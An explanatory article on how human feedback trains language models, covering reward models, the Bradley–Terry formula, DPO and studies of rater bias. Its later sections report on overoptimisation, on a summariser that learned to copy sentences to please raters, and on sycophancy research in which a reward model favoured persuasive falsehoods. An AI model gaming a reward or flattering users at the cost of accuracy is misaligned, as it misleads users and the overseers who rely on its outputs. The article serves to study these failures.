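# Human feedback as a measure of output quality in training language models

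## How does a human judgment become a training signal?

In language model training, human feedback means people's judgments of a model's outputs. A rater gives one output an overall rating, or reads two and picks the better one, and developers use many thousands of these judgments to change how the model writes. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how well people would judge an output and give that prediction as a single number. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Whether this gives a better model depends on whether the answers people choose are actually better, and on how accurately the later training steps reflect those choices.

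Developers turn to people because nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer. The simplest alternative is to train the model to imitate human examples. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out that the training loss for imitation does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and that it trains the model to imitate bad examples as well as good ones. Automatic measures are also poor substitutes for human judgment. ROUGE, a standard measure for summaries, scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written reference. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with raters on about 57% of pairs when both summaries came from imitation-trained models, but on only about 50% of pairs from their own feedback-trained model, which is no better than chance.

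People can often tell which of two texts is better even when they could not write the better one themselves. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, gives this as a core intuition for why the method works. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected human feedback to have its largest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise, and they chose open conversation as their task partly for that reason.

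### One comparison, step by step

For example, Stiennon and colleagues print a short Reddit post by a young man who has his first ever date tomorrow, with a girl he met at a festival a few days ago. They will cycle to the beach, and he is nervous and wants tips on what to bring and do. Summary A, from an imitation-trained model, mentions the girl, the beach and the request for tips. Summary B, from a feedback-trained model, leaves out the girl but says that this is his first date, that it is tomorrow, that he will be cycling and that he is nervous.

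Suppose a rater compares two summaries of a post, A and B, and picks B as the one that better conveys the post to someone who cannot read it. The dataset records the post, the winner and the loser, but not the reason for the choice, which may have been B's extra detail, its friendlier tone or just its slightly greater length. Stiennon and colleagues released almost 65,000 comparisons of this kind. They asked raters for choices instead of scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) had also used choices, and reported that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores and that comparisons were almost as useful.

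The reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward r, for a given prompt and answer. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two rewards are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A's reward is higher by 1, raters should choose A about 73% of the time; a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

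Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the dataset. In the beach example, if the model already scores B one point above A, the rater's choice of B adds a loss of 0.31. If it scores A one point above B, the same choice adds 1.31, and training raises B's score relative to A's more strongly.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every summary of the same post would change no prediction, so a reward has no natural zero and no meaning as an absolute grade. The formula also assumes that answers can be ranked on a single scale. If raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three numbers can reproduce their choices. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert lists such cycles, drift over time, and sensitivity to framing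 among the ways real preferences break the theory's assumptions.

The formula can still fit well in practice. Bai and colleagues checked how often raters had chosen the higher-scored answer at each size of score gap. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the frequencies followed the formula closely. The score is therefore a sound prediction of what raters will choose, at least for text like the text it was trained on, but this doesn't show whether they choose well.

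### From a score to a trained policy

Once the reward model exists, training no longer needs a rater at every step. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes a summary of a new post. The reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (in most of the early work, proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million of these trials per policy, using reward models trained on at most about 60,000 human judgments. Most of the training signal is therefore the reward model's extrapolation from the cases people judged.

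The training objective has two parts:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an output, π the policy and π_ref the starting model. The first part is the average reward of the policy's outputs. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over outputs has moved from the starting model's. For a single output, the penalty is β times the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). If β is 0.1, an output that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the starting model has a penalty of about 0.23 points of reward.

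Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since the model's scores for other text have little basis. In their experiments on style, Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Raters judged only whether a continuation was, say, positive in tone, so their judgments covered only part of what made the outputs good.

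A reward model can also improve outputs without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to the same prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that this leaves the underlying model unchanged and uses extra computation on each query instead. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one when used for RLHF. This is because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on their size.

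Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the probability of an output is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

A one-point lead in reward multiplies an output's initial probability relative to its rival's by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Solving the equation for r gives the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between two rewards, so direct preference optimisation (DPO) can train the policy directly on the comparisons. It raises the probability of each winner relative to its loser, with larger steps where the policy has the order wrong. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched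 or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue. It simplifies training but relies on the same raters' choices and the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so it leaves open what those choices measure.

### Four links that can come apart

The process connects four things: the quality of an answer, the rating people give it, the reward a model learns from ratings, and the behaviour that training on that reward produces. Each after the first is a proxy for the one before it, and each step can fail in a different way.

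A rater can choose the worse answer. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying is not helpful and asked them to pick the more helpful and honest response. The crowdworkers still often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking them. Raters may also misread the task. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) note that their raters had not written the prompts and could only infer what the users wanted.

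A reward model can mispredict raters' choices, though on average it predicts them about as well as another person would. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted their training raters' choices 72% of the time, and those raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. But an average can hide a consistent bias. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues was more biased toward longer summaries than people were. Raters made small edits to improve summaries, and when an edit made the summary shorter, a separate group of people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

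It is not always clear which link has failed. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. In one, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other is fluent, detailed and subtly wrong, and the reward model scored it much higher. They suspect that the input was unfamiliar, since people had written both answers and the reward model had been trained only on text written by models. But a rater who did not check the facts might well have made the same choice, in which case the reward model would have predicted the rater's preference correctly.

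Training the policy to maximise reward can produce outputs that score well for reasons no rater would endorse. Stiennon and colleagues found that light training improved their summaries, but when they pushed the score much higher, raters judged the summaries to be worse. This effect is known as overoptimisation.

The last comparison, between the trained behaviour and the quality originally wanted, is often the hardest to make because the usual test is to ask raters again. Ziegler and colleagues call it perilous to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who trained it, since success may show only that the model has fitted those people's judgments. Their own summarisation model, for example, learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters took copied text as a quick sign of accuracy.

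### How the method reached chatbots

Christiano and colleagues developed this approach in 2017 for Atari games and simulated robots. Raters compared video clips one to two seconds long, and the system needed feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the game or simulator. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method, with the KL penalty, to the pretrained language model GPT-2. About 5,000 judgments were enough to change the style of its text. Summarisation took 60,000 judgments and produced the copying model.

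Stiennon and colleagues addressed that failure in 2020 by giving raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, and by constantly checking agreement between raters and researchers. Raters preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method from summarization to any request customers typed. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. Raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 even when it had less than a hundredth of the parameters. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, also in 2022, had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations and choose between two replies at every turn. They retrained the reward model and the policy roughly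 every week on fresh comparisons, so that the reward model's training data included the policy's recent outputs.

The definition of quality became looser as the tasks became broader. Stiennon and colleagues stated a criterion for a good summary and trained raters to apply it. Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, and later found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of choices.

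### Human feedback in current training

In 2026, human feedback is one of several sources of reward. AI feedback, in which a language model makes the judgments, was an early alternative. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used it to train for harmlessness but kept human comparisons for helpfulness. Two other kinds of reward have since become common. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes verifiable rewards, where a program checks an answer, for example against a known solution, from rubric rewards, where a language model checks an output against explicit criteria and combines the results into one number. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), reinforcement learning on such tasks is now a standard stage of training after the initial text prediction. The training runs in that paper use no KL penalty.

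Programs can check a proof or a piece of code, but according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, they cannot check the vast majority of real-world tasks. Developers therefore combine methods. NVIDIA's recipe in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) includes a stage with verifiable rewards in 21 environments at once, from mathematics and coding to safety and chat. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a separate RLHF stage that uses HelpSteer3, a public set of human preferences, and human preference data from Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. In that stage, a generative reward model, which is a language model that reasons in text before it gives its verdict, compares every pair of answers that the policy writes to a prompt.

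Later recipes move further from the single overall judgment. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports an RLHF stage that uses newly collected preference data and replaces the overall score with an average of separate rubric scores as the reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a scalar reward model trained on extensive human annotation as the traditional approach to hard-to-verify tasks, and instead uses rubric-guided data and a generative reward model. Human judgments still enter these systems, but often indirectly, through the data used to train the judge model or the criteria it applies.

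Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the newest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

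## Which parts of an answer's quality does an overall rating capture?

An overall rating gives an answer a single number, even if the answer is accurate but badly organised. To find out which qualities that number reflects, researchers collect separate judgments of each quality and check how closely they correlate with the overall rating. This requires a list of qualities, and people who evaluate computer-written text have never agreed on one.

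Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, read 165 papers that reported human evaluations, published at the main conferences on natural language generation between 2000 and 2019. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single criteria, under 204 names. When Howcroft and colleagues grouped these by what the evaluators had apparently measured, they found 71 distinct criteria. "Fluency" alone had 15 meanings, including grammaticality, likeness to human writing, and the quality of the text as a whole. Just over half of the papers defined none of their criteria. The figure of 71 is itself uncertain, because the annotators agreed only weakly about which criterion a given paper had measured.

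Howcroft and colleagues also found fifty evaluation questions that mixed two or more criteria, for example by describing fluency as both grammatical and readable. Each evaluator has to decide how much each criterion counts when answering such a question, and has to do this for every aspect of quality when giving an overall rating.

Two answers can get the same overall rating even when one contains a serious error. Suppose a user asks how to remove the pedals from a bicycle. The left pedal has a reversed thread, so it loosens clockwise. Answer A gives the right direction for each side, but in one rambling paragraph. Answer B is a clear list of steps, but it wrongly tells the user to turn both pedals anticlockwise, which tightens the left one. A rater might give A 5 for accuracy and 2 for clarity, and B 2 for accuracy and 5 for clarity. If the overall rating is the average, both answers get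 3.5. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to score them equally, even though B would leave the user with a jammed pedal and A is only harder to read.

### Ten kinds of error

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran one of the more direct tests of whether raters give accuracy and clarity equal weight. The prompts asked for summaries of news articles, sales descriptions based on product specifications, and answers to how-to questions from wikiHow. The 900 outputs came from four language models of the time and a set of human-written reference texts.

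One group of crowdworkers marked whether each output contained each of ten kinds of error. A different group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, imagining that they had sent the prompt themselves. Nobody could take part in both groups, so the checklist could not influence the scores. Each output received four judgments of each type. The researchers averaged the scores and took the most common answer on each error. The shares below are averages over the five sources.

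| Error type | What the crowdworkers looked for | Share of outputs marked |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Factually incorrect, whatever the request said | 6.0% |
| Inconsistency | Misrepresents information from the request | 5.7% |
| Relevance | Goes off topic | 5.2% |
| Repetition | Repeats items or phrases | 2.8% |
| Formatting | Ignores a requested format or length | 2.6% |
| Refusal | Refuses a reasonable request | 1.9% |
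| Contradiction | Contradicts itself | 1.6% |
| Fluency | Grammar or spelling mistakes | 1.1% |
| Scope | Acts like a person, or offers what a chatbot cannot do | 0.7% |
| Harmfulness | Unsafe or offensive | 0.3% |

The list contains only faults, and the researchers dropped criteria they considered too subjective, such as ease of understanding. The experiment therefore can't show how much raters would mind the rambling paragraph in answer A.

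To relate the errors to the scores, Hosking and colleagues fitted a linear regression:

predicted score = b − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

Each e is 1 if the output has that error and 0 otherwise, and each weight w is the number of points that the error takes off the rating when everything else stays the same. The regression is a variant called the Lasso, which adds a penalty of 0.01 times the total size of the weights. This penalty pushes weak or poorly supported weights to exactly zero, so the regression also selects which errors matter.

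Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest, so a rater's overall score fell sharply when the model declined a reasonable request. Factual errors and inconsistency also lowered the score, but much less.

### What a zero or a small weight can mean

Four error types had no weight in the overall rating. Hosking and colleagues note that these were also the rarest, at under 1% of outputs. Judging by their reported error rates, the four are harmfulness, scope, fluency and contradiction, although the last two were slightly above 1%. The prompts asked for summaries and recipes, and the models almost never produced harmful text, so Hosking and colleagues do not conclude that raters are indifferent to it.

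The way the Lasso shrinks weights supports this reading. In its usual form, and if errors occur independently, the penalty shrinks each weight by about 0.01 / (p(1 − p)) points, where p is the share of outputs with the error. That is 3.6 points for harmfulness, 1.5 for scope errors, 0.9 for fluency and about 0.65 for contradiction. An error that lowers ratings by less than this gets a weight of zero. Ratings run from 1 to 5, so harmfulness would have had to lower them by almost the full range to get any weight.

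Rarity cannot explain the low weight of factual errors, though, because they were the most common kind of error. The same formula takes off less than 0.2 points for them and more than half a point for refusals, which still had the largest weight. If anything, the method understates the gap between the two.

An error type can have a large weight but little influence on the ratings overall if it is rare. Refusals had the largest weight, but that weight is based on only about 17 of the 900 outputs and explains little of why one ordinary answer scored higher than another. Factual errors appeared in about 54 outputs. A model that never refuses could have a high average score and still make many mistakes.

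Factuality may have a low weight because raters notice false statements and forgive them, or because they never notice them. Hosking and colleagues told the people marking errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but didn't tell the people scoring overall quality to do so. Even the people marking errors missed many. They agreed with one another much less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). In a second round of outputs, crowdworkers marked factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, while the researchers, checking a subset themselves, found them in 20.3%. An assertive tone made crowdworkers miss even more.

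Missed errors also distort the regression. If many of the outputs recorded as correct are wrong, the regression is partly comparing wrong answers with each other, and the weight on accuracy shrinks towards zero. Raters may therefore care about accuracy more than the weight suggests. This makes no difference to a reward model trained on the scores, because the policy isn't penalized for errors that raters miss. But it matters to anyone trying to improve the ratings, because more time and better tools for checking would help raters who overlook errors but do little for raters who notice them and don't mind.

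### First impressions spill over

The regression also assumes that each type of error mark measures something different. Hosking and colleagues tested this by making one of the two outputs in some pairs a "distractor", the same model's answer to a different prompt. For example, a crowdworker might see a question about making sloe gin followed by instructions for something else. Such an answer is off topic and inconsistent with the request, but it is no more likely than the model's other answers to contain false statements or contradict itself.

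The crowdworkers were paying attention, since they rated the distractor lower than its partner more than 97% of the time. They correctly marked it down for relevance and inconsistency but not for repetition, refusal or formatting. However, they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although they had been instructed that correct but irrelevant information should pass on both counts.

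Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick opinion of the whole answer and let it influence their individual judgments, which psychologists call a halo effect. Part of the result could also be explained by crowdworkers misreading the question. A crowdworker who reads a summary of the wrong article may call it false because it misdescribes the article on the screen. This would explain the factuality marks better than the marks for self-contradiction, which depend on the answer alone.

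The spill-over was also selective. A bad impression lowered the marks for factual accuracy and consistency, but not those for repetition or formatting. Readers can easily see whether a list repeats itself or an answer refuses. Finding a false statement, or two statements that conflict, takes work, and raters who don't do that work seem to rely on their general impression instead. Their ratings are therefore least independent on the criteria for which a developer would most like an independent check.

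Agreement between criterion scores and overall ratings can be misleading. If a poor general impression lowers both the factuality score and the overall rating, the two will correlate even when nobody has checked a fact. Using separate groups of raters for the two scores reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a clumsy answer makes a poor impression on both groups. The low weight on factuality may therefore be too low because raters missed errors, but it may also be inflated because some marks for factual errors really reflect dislike of the answer.

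The crowdworkers who marked errors also gave an overall score at the end, and these scores correlated more strongly with almost every error type than the other group's overall scores did. Hosking and colleagues interpret this as priming, where people who have just looked for an error give it more weight. A halo effect within each person's answers would produce the same pattern.

### When the parts do not add up

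A linear regression assumes that each fault lowers the overall rating by a fixed amount, so a factual error counts the same in a clear answer as in a muddled one. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, examine what goes wrong when that assumption fails. They assume only that a better score on one criterion never lowers the overall rating, which allows for thresholds, vetoes and criteria that matter only in combination.

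The bicycle example shows how much an overall rating depends on the rule for combining scores. A third answer, C, has the directions right but leaves out the tool, and its prose is readable if slightly long, so it scores 4 on accuracy and 3 on clarity. A rater could average the two scores, use the lower one, or multiply them and take the square root to stay on the same scale.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Average | Lower of the two | Root of the product |
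|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.2 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

A rater who averages rates all three answers equally, but one who uses either of the other two rules prefers C. A and B get equal ratings under all three rules.

Kitch and Shah prove that no linear model can closely approximate some rules for combining criteria into an overall score, even if the model transforms each criterion first and includes interactions between them. In the worst case, its error is within a constant factor of the error from random guessing. In simulations where the lowest weighted criterion score determined the overall score, linear regression had 1.2 times the error of their more flexible method with 50 ratings and over 13 times the error with 1,000. More ratings did not help linear regression because it cannot represent this rule.

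Kitch and Shah show that the weights can even come out in the wrong order when some combinations of scores are more common than others. Suppose raters give 5 to answers that are both accurate and clear, and 1 to everything else, so the two criteria are equally important. Out of 200 answers, 80 are accurate and clear, 80 accurate but unclear, 20 clear but inaccurate, and 20 neither. Accurate answers then average 3 points and inaccurate ones 1, a difference of 2. Clear answers average 4.2 and unclear ones 1, a difference of 3.2. Because accuracy and clarity are unrelated in this sample, a linear regression returns those differences as its weights, which makes clarity look more important. If raters instead give 1.5 to the accurate but unclear answers, accuracy alone raises the rating more than clarity alone does, but the regression still gives clarity the larger weight, 2.8 against 2.25.

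Accuracy affects the overall rating less here because most answers are already accurate. When raters want two qualities together, the scarcer one appears to affect the rating more, and which one is scarcer depends on the model that wrote the answers.

This probably doesn't affect the coverage experiment much, because errors there were rare and most faulty outputs had only one. If factual errors and inconsistencies occurred independently, only about three of the 900 outputs had both. The weights mostly describe how much a single fault lowers the rating of an otherwise clean answer, which a linear model can estimate well enough. Hosking and colleagues also refitted the regression ten times, leaving out one error type each time, and the remaining weights barely changed. But the experiment can't show how faults combine. Refusals also weren't independent of other errors. Crowdworkers often marked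 them as irrelevant and badly formatted too, so the regression may have divided the effect of the same outputs among the three weights.

Kitch and Shah compared their method with a linear model on several hundred thousand Tripadvisor hotel reviews that included an overall rating and ratings on six criteria, such as cleanliness and location. Their method cut the avoidable part of the prediction error by up to 69%, but that part was small compared with the noise in the ratings. A linear model can therefore predict overall ratings almost as well as a better model and still describe poorly how people arrive at them.

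A single set of weights can also hide disagreement between people. Kitch and Shah used reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, to estimate the common rule by which reviewers turn scores for soundness, presentation and contribution into an overall rating. Under a simplified model of the process, nearly 16% of decisions on papers would change if every reviewer applied that rule to their own criterion scores. Crowdworkers who choose their own criteria have more room to differ than these experts, who fill in a structured form.

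### Do the weights hold for newer models?

Hosking and colleagues studied outputs from 2023 models. The best public series of later data is NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, in which raters score each answer for overall helpfulness and for four attributes: correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The first, *HelpSteer* (2023), used one rater per answer. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used at least three and collected about 21,000 answers, mostly from stronger models.

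Between the two datasets, the correlation of correctness with helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94, while that of coherence fell from 0.63 to 0.50 and that of verbosity from 0.26 to 0.06. Wang and colleagues attribute coherence's weaker correlation to stronger models. With the average coherence score at 3.6 out of 4, they argue, coherence varied too little to affect helpfulness much, so correctness decided more of the rating. We would expect this pattern if raters want both qualities and most answers are already coherent. How strongly a criterion correlates with helpfulness therefore depends partly on the models being rated, and a ranking of criteria from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

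The 0.94 correlation between correctness and helpfulness is compatible with the low weight on factuality because the two numbers measure different things. "Correctness" in these datasets includes completeness, so an answer gets the lowest score if it is false, is irrelevant or does not attempt the task. Correctness therefore covers several of the ten error types, including refusal. The same person also gave both scores, so a halo effect could raise the correlation. Filtering also removed about half of all annotations, including those for answers on which raters differed too much about helpfulness.

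In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters compare the two answers to each prompt and write down why they preferred one. These preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in the answers' helpfulness scores, so findings about overall ratings probably apply to pairwise comparisons as well. A language model sorted the written reasons. About 61% discussed correctness or completeness, and 30% discussed coherence or clarity. On more specific aspects, 64% discussed how informative the answers were, and only 16% discussed how truthful they were.

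That gap fits the low weight on factual errors, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because raters couldn't choose between two answers on accuracy if both were accurate. People also can't always report why they preferred an answer. Reasons to do with style were rare, at about 6%, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidance kept raters focused on substance. But a rater who preferred an answer for its friendly tone might well have written that it was more helpful.

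The guidance limits what the data can show about raters' own priorities, because it told them to put instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the successor dataset, contains over 40,000 comparisons of answers from 17 models, with specialist raters for science, code and languages other than English. Its guidelines go further, telling raters to base preferences on overall helpfulness, then correctness and completeness, then coherence, and to consider length and complexity only when all else is equal. A regression on such data would largely measure how well raters followed the guidelines. This may be an advantage for a developer, since a stated order of priorities is easier to defend than one that crowdworkers improvise.

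When raters use their own criteria, the results are in some respects closer to those from 2023. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) relates ratings to measurable features of the text and compares answers while controlling for the prompt, the model and the order of presentation.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length had the strongest association with ratings, at 5.56 points for each standard deviation. Relevance to the prompt was associated with ratings 3.69 points higher, coherence with ratings 1.58 points higher, and refusal or disclaimer language with ratings 2.14 points lower. None of these features measures whether an answer is true, so the study doesn't show whether factual errors still lower ratings as little as they did before.

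The penalty for refusing varies by topic and dataset. It was smaller in conversations about controversial topics, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that refusal hardly separates chosen from rejected answers in its preference data. One likely reason for the difference is that Hosking and colleagues counted only refusals of reasonable requests. A refusal can be the better answer to a harmful request, so the two effects cancel out in a dataset that mixes both kinds of request.

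New uses of language models also add criteria that older lists lack. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies assistants that draw on stored information about the user. Their answers can be accurate and clear but still bring up something personal at the wrong moment. Adding criteria for the appropriate use of memory to general attributes of the answers improved predictions of people's choices for all three models that wrote the answers. Weights learned from human choices also predicted those choices better than a language model that balanced the criteria itself.

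## Which features sway raters apart from an answer's merit?

A confounder is a feature of an answer, such as a confident tone, that changes its rating without a matching change in its quality. Researchers test for one by varying the feature, either holding the answer's quality fixed or measuring it separately, and checking whether the rating changes when the quality does not.

The test is easiest to apply to features outside the text. Arena, a website for comparing models' answers, found in 2026 that voters in a new format favoured the answer on the left. Position doesn't affect an answer's quality, so the whole effect is bias. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes how the site now corrects for it.

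Loading time is less clearly separate from merit. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar service, whose users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But a slow model may have reasoned for longer, so some of the preference may be deserved. This problem arises more often with features of the text, because a writer can seldom change them without changing what the answer says.

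### Length

Length is hard to separate from merit because a longer answer may also say more. Adding two sentences on which spanner to use would make a short, correct answer about removing bicycle pedals more useful, but adding the same amount of text on the pleasures of cycling would not. Someone who had only the answers' lengths and the raters' votes couldn't tell these two cases apart.

On Scale AI's service, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival (a token is a word or part of one) won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive.

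*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that voters' preference for longer answers was weaker for factual lookups than overall. The study analysed about 12,000 votes on models that search the web, adding length as an extra term to the Bradley–Terry formula. The coefficient for length was 0.334 overall and 0.156 for factual lookups. A simple liking for long answers should have a similar effect on every kind of question, so the difference suggests that voters partly want length where there is more to say, though padding may also be easier to notice in the answer to a simple question.

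### Confident wording

Tone is easier to vary than length, because researchers can tell a model to change it. Hosking and colleagues did this in a second experiment with 1,500 outputs, using the same three kinds of prompt as in their study of error types. They instructed the models to respond in a cautious and uncertain way, in an authoritative and persuasive way, in simple words as if for a child, or in complex and technical language. A fifth set of outputs had no added instruction. The crowdworkers saw the prompts and answers but not the instructions, and separate groups scored overall quality, marked errors, and rated assertiveness and complexity from 1 to 5.

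An instruction about tone might also change how accurate the answers are, so the researchers needed a separate measure of merit. They annotated 300 examples for each error type themselves and used these annotations to estimate the true error rates.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
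| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The crowdworkers marked the fewest factual errors in assertive answers and the most in cautious ones. The researchers found the fewest in cautious answers and about twice as many in assertive ones. They found errors about eleven times as often as the crowdworkers did in assertive answers, but less than twice as often in cautious ones. The crowdworkers also overlooked repetition in assertive answers, marking it in 1.2% of them, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. Spotting a repeated phrase takes no outside knowledge, so a lack of expertise can't fully explain what the crowdworkers missed.

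It is less certain that the assertive answers really were less accurate. The researchers' percentages correspond to about 6 factual errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones, and differences that small could easily be chance. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the cautious answers might contain fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims. The confounding would remain even if all three groups were equally accurate, because the crowdworkers' marks still fell as the tone became more confident.

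The experiment has two other weaknesses. The "experts" were the authors, who knew the hypothesis and could see the tone of each answer, so they may have checked confident answers more thoroughly. The cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main comparison, so the remaining cautious answers come only from prompts the models did not refuse, and the groups no longer match exactly. They report that including refusals does not significantly change the conclusions.

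Overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. These figures are weaker evidence of bias than the error marks, because the assertiveness question asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and good answers are usually more persuasive. The two traits also overlapped, since crowdworkers tended to rate answers in simple language as less assertive. The effect of the instructions is more informative. The assertive and complex versions scored slightly higher than the ordinary answers, and the cautious versions scored lowest. Their lower scores may be partly fair, since someone who wants a recipe has good reason to dislike an answer full of doubts about it.

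Confidence does not have to rise with quality, though. Raters scored Command 52B, one of the five models, as less assertive than the others at the same level of quality.

### Agreement with the user

A rater may also favour an answer because it agrees with the user. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a preference for sycophancy in the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected.

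"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's stated beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the human choice from these labels. It was right on 71.3% of the pairs not used to fit it, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. The 23 features therefore account for most of what earlier models could predict about these choices.

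No single feature had a large effect. The strongest changed an answer's chance of winning by about 6 percentage points, all else equal. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances.

This doesn't yet show that the raters rewarded sycophancy, because the "matching" feature combines beliefs with preferences and covers both good service and flattery. If a user mentions being vegetarian and asks for a dinner recipe, an answer without meat matches the user's preferences and is the better answer. If a user says that the Earth is round, a truthful answer matches the user's belief. The regression controls for truthfulness, but only as GPT-4 judged it.

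In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, from "climate change is a hoax" to "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". For each one, a model wrote both a truthful correction with an explanation and a persuasive argument for the misconception. To make the false argument as convincing as possible, the researchers chose the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers then compared each pair without looking anything up.

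People usually preferred the truthful answer, but less often as the misconceptions became harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2 also usually gave the higher score to a correction that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false argument higher 45% of the time.

The crowdworkers in this experiment were not the users who held the false beliefs, so they had no reason to feel flattered. The result shows that people without access to sources can mistake a persuasive falsehood for the truth. This is closer to the effect of confident wording than to a liking for agreement. The test was also severe, because it used the best of thousands of attempts to deceive, and few ordinary answers are selected that way.

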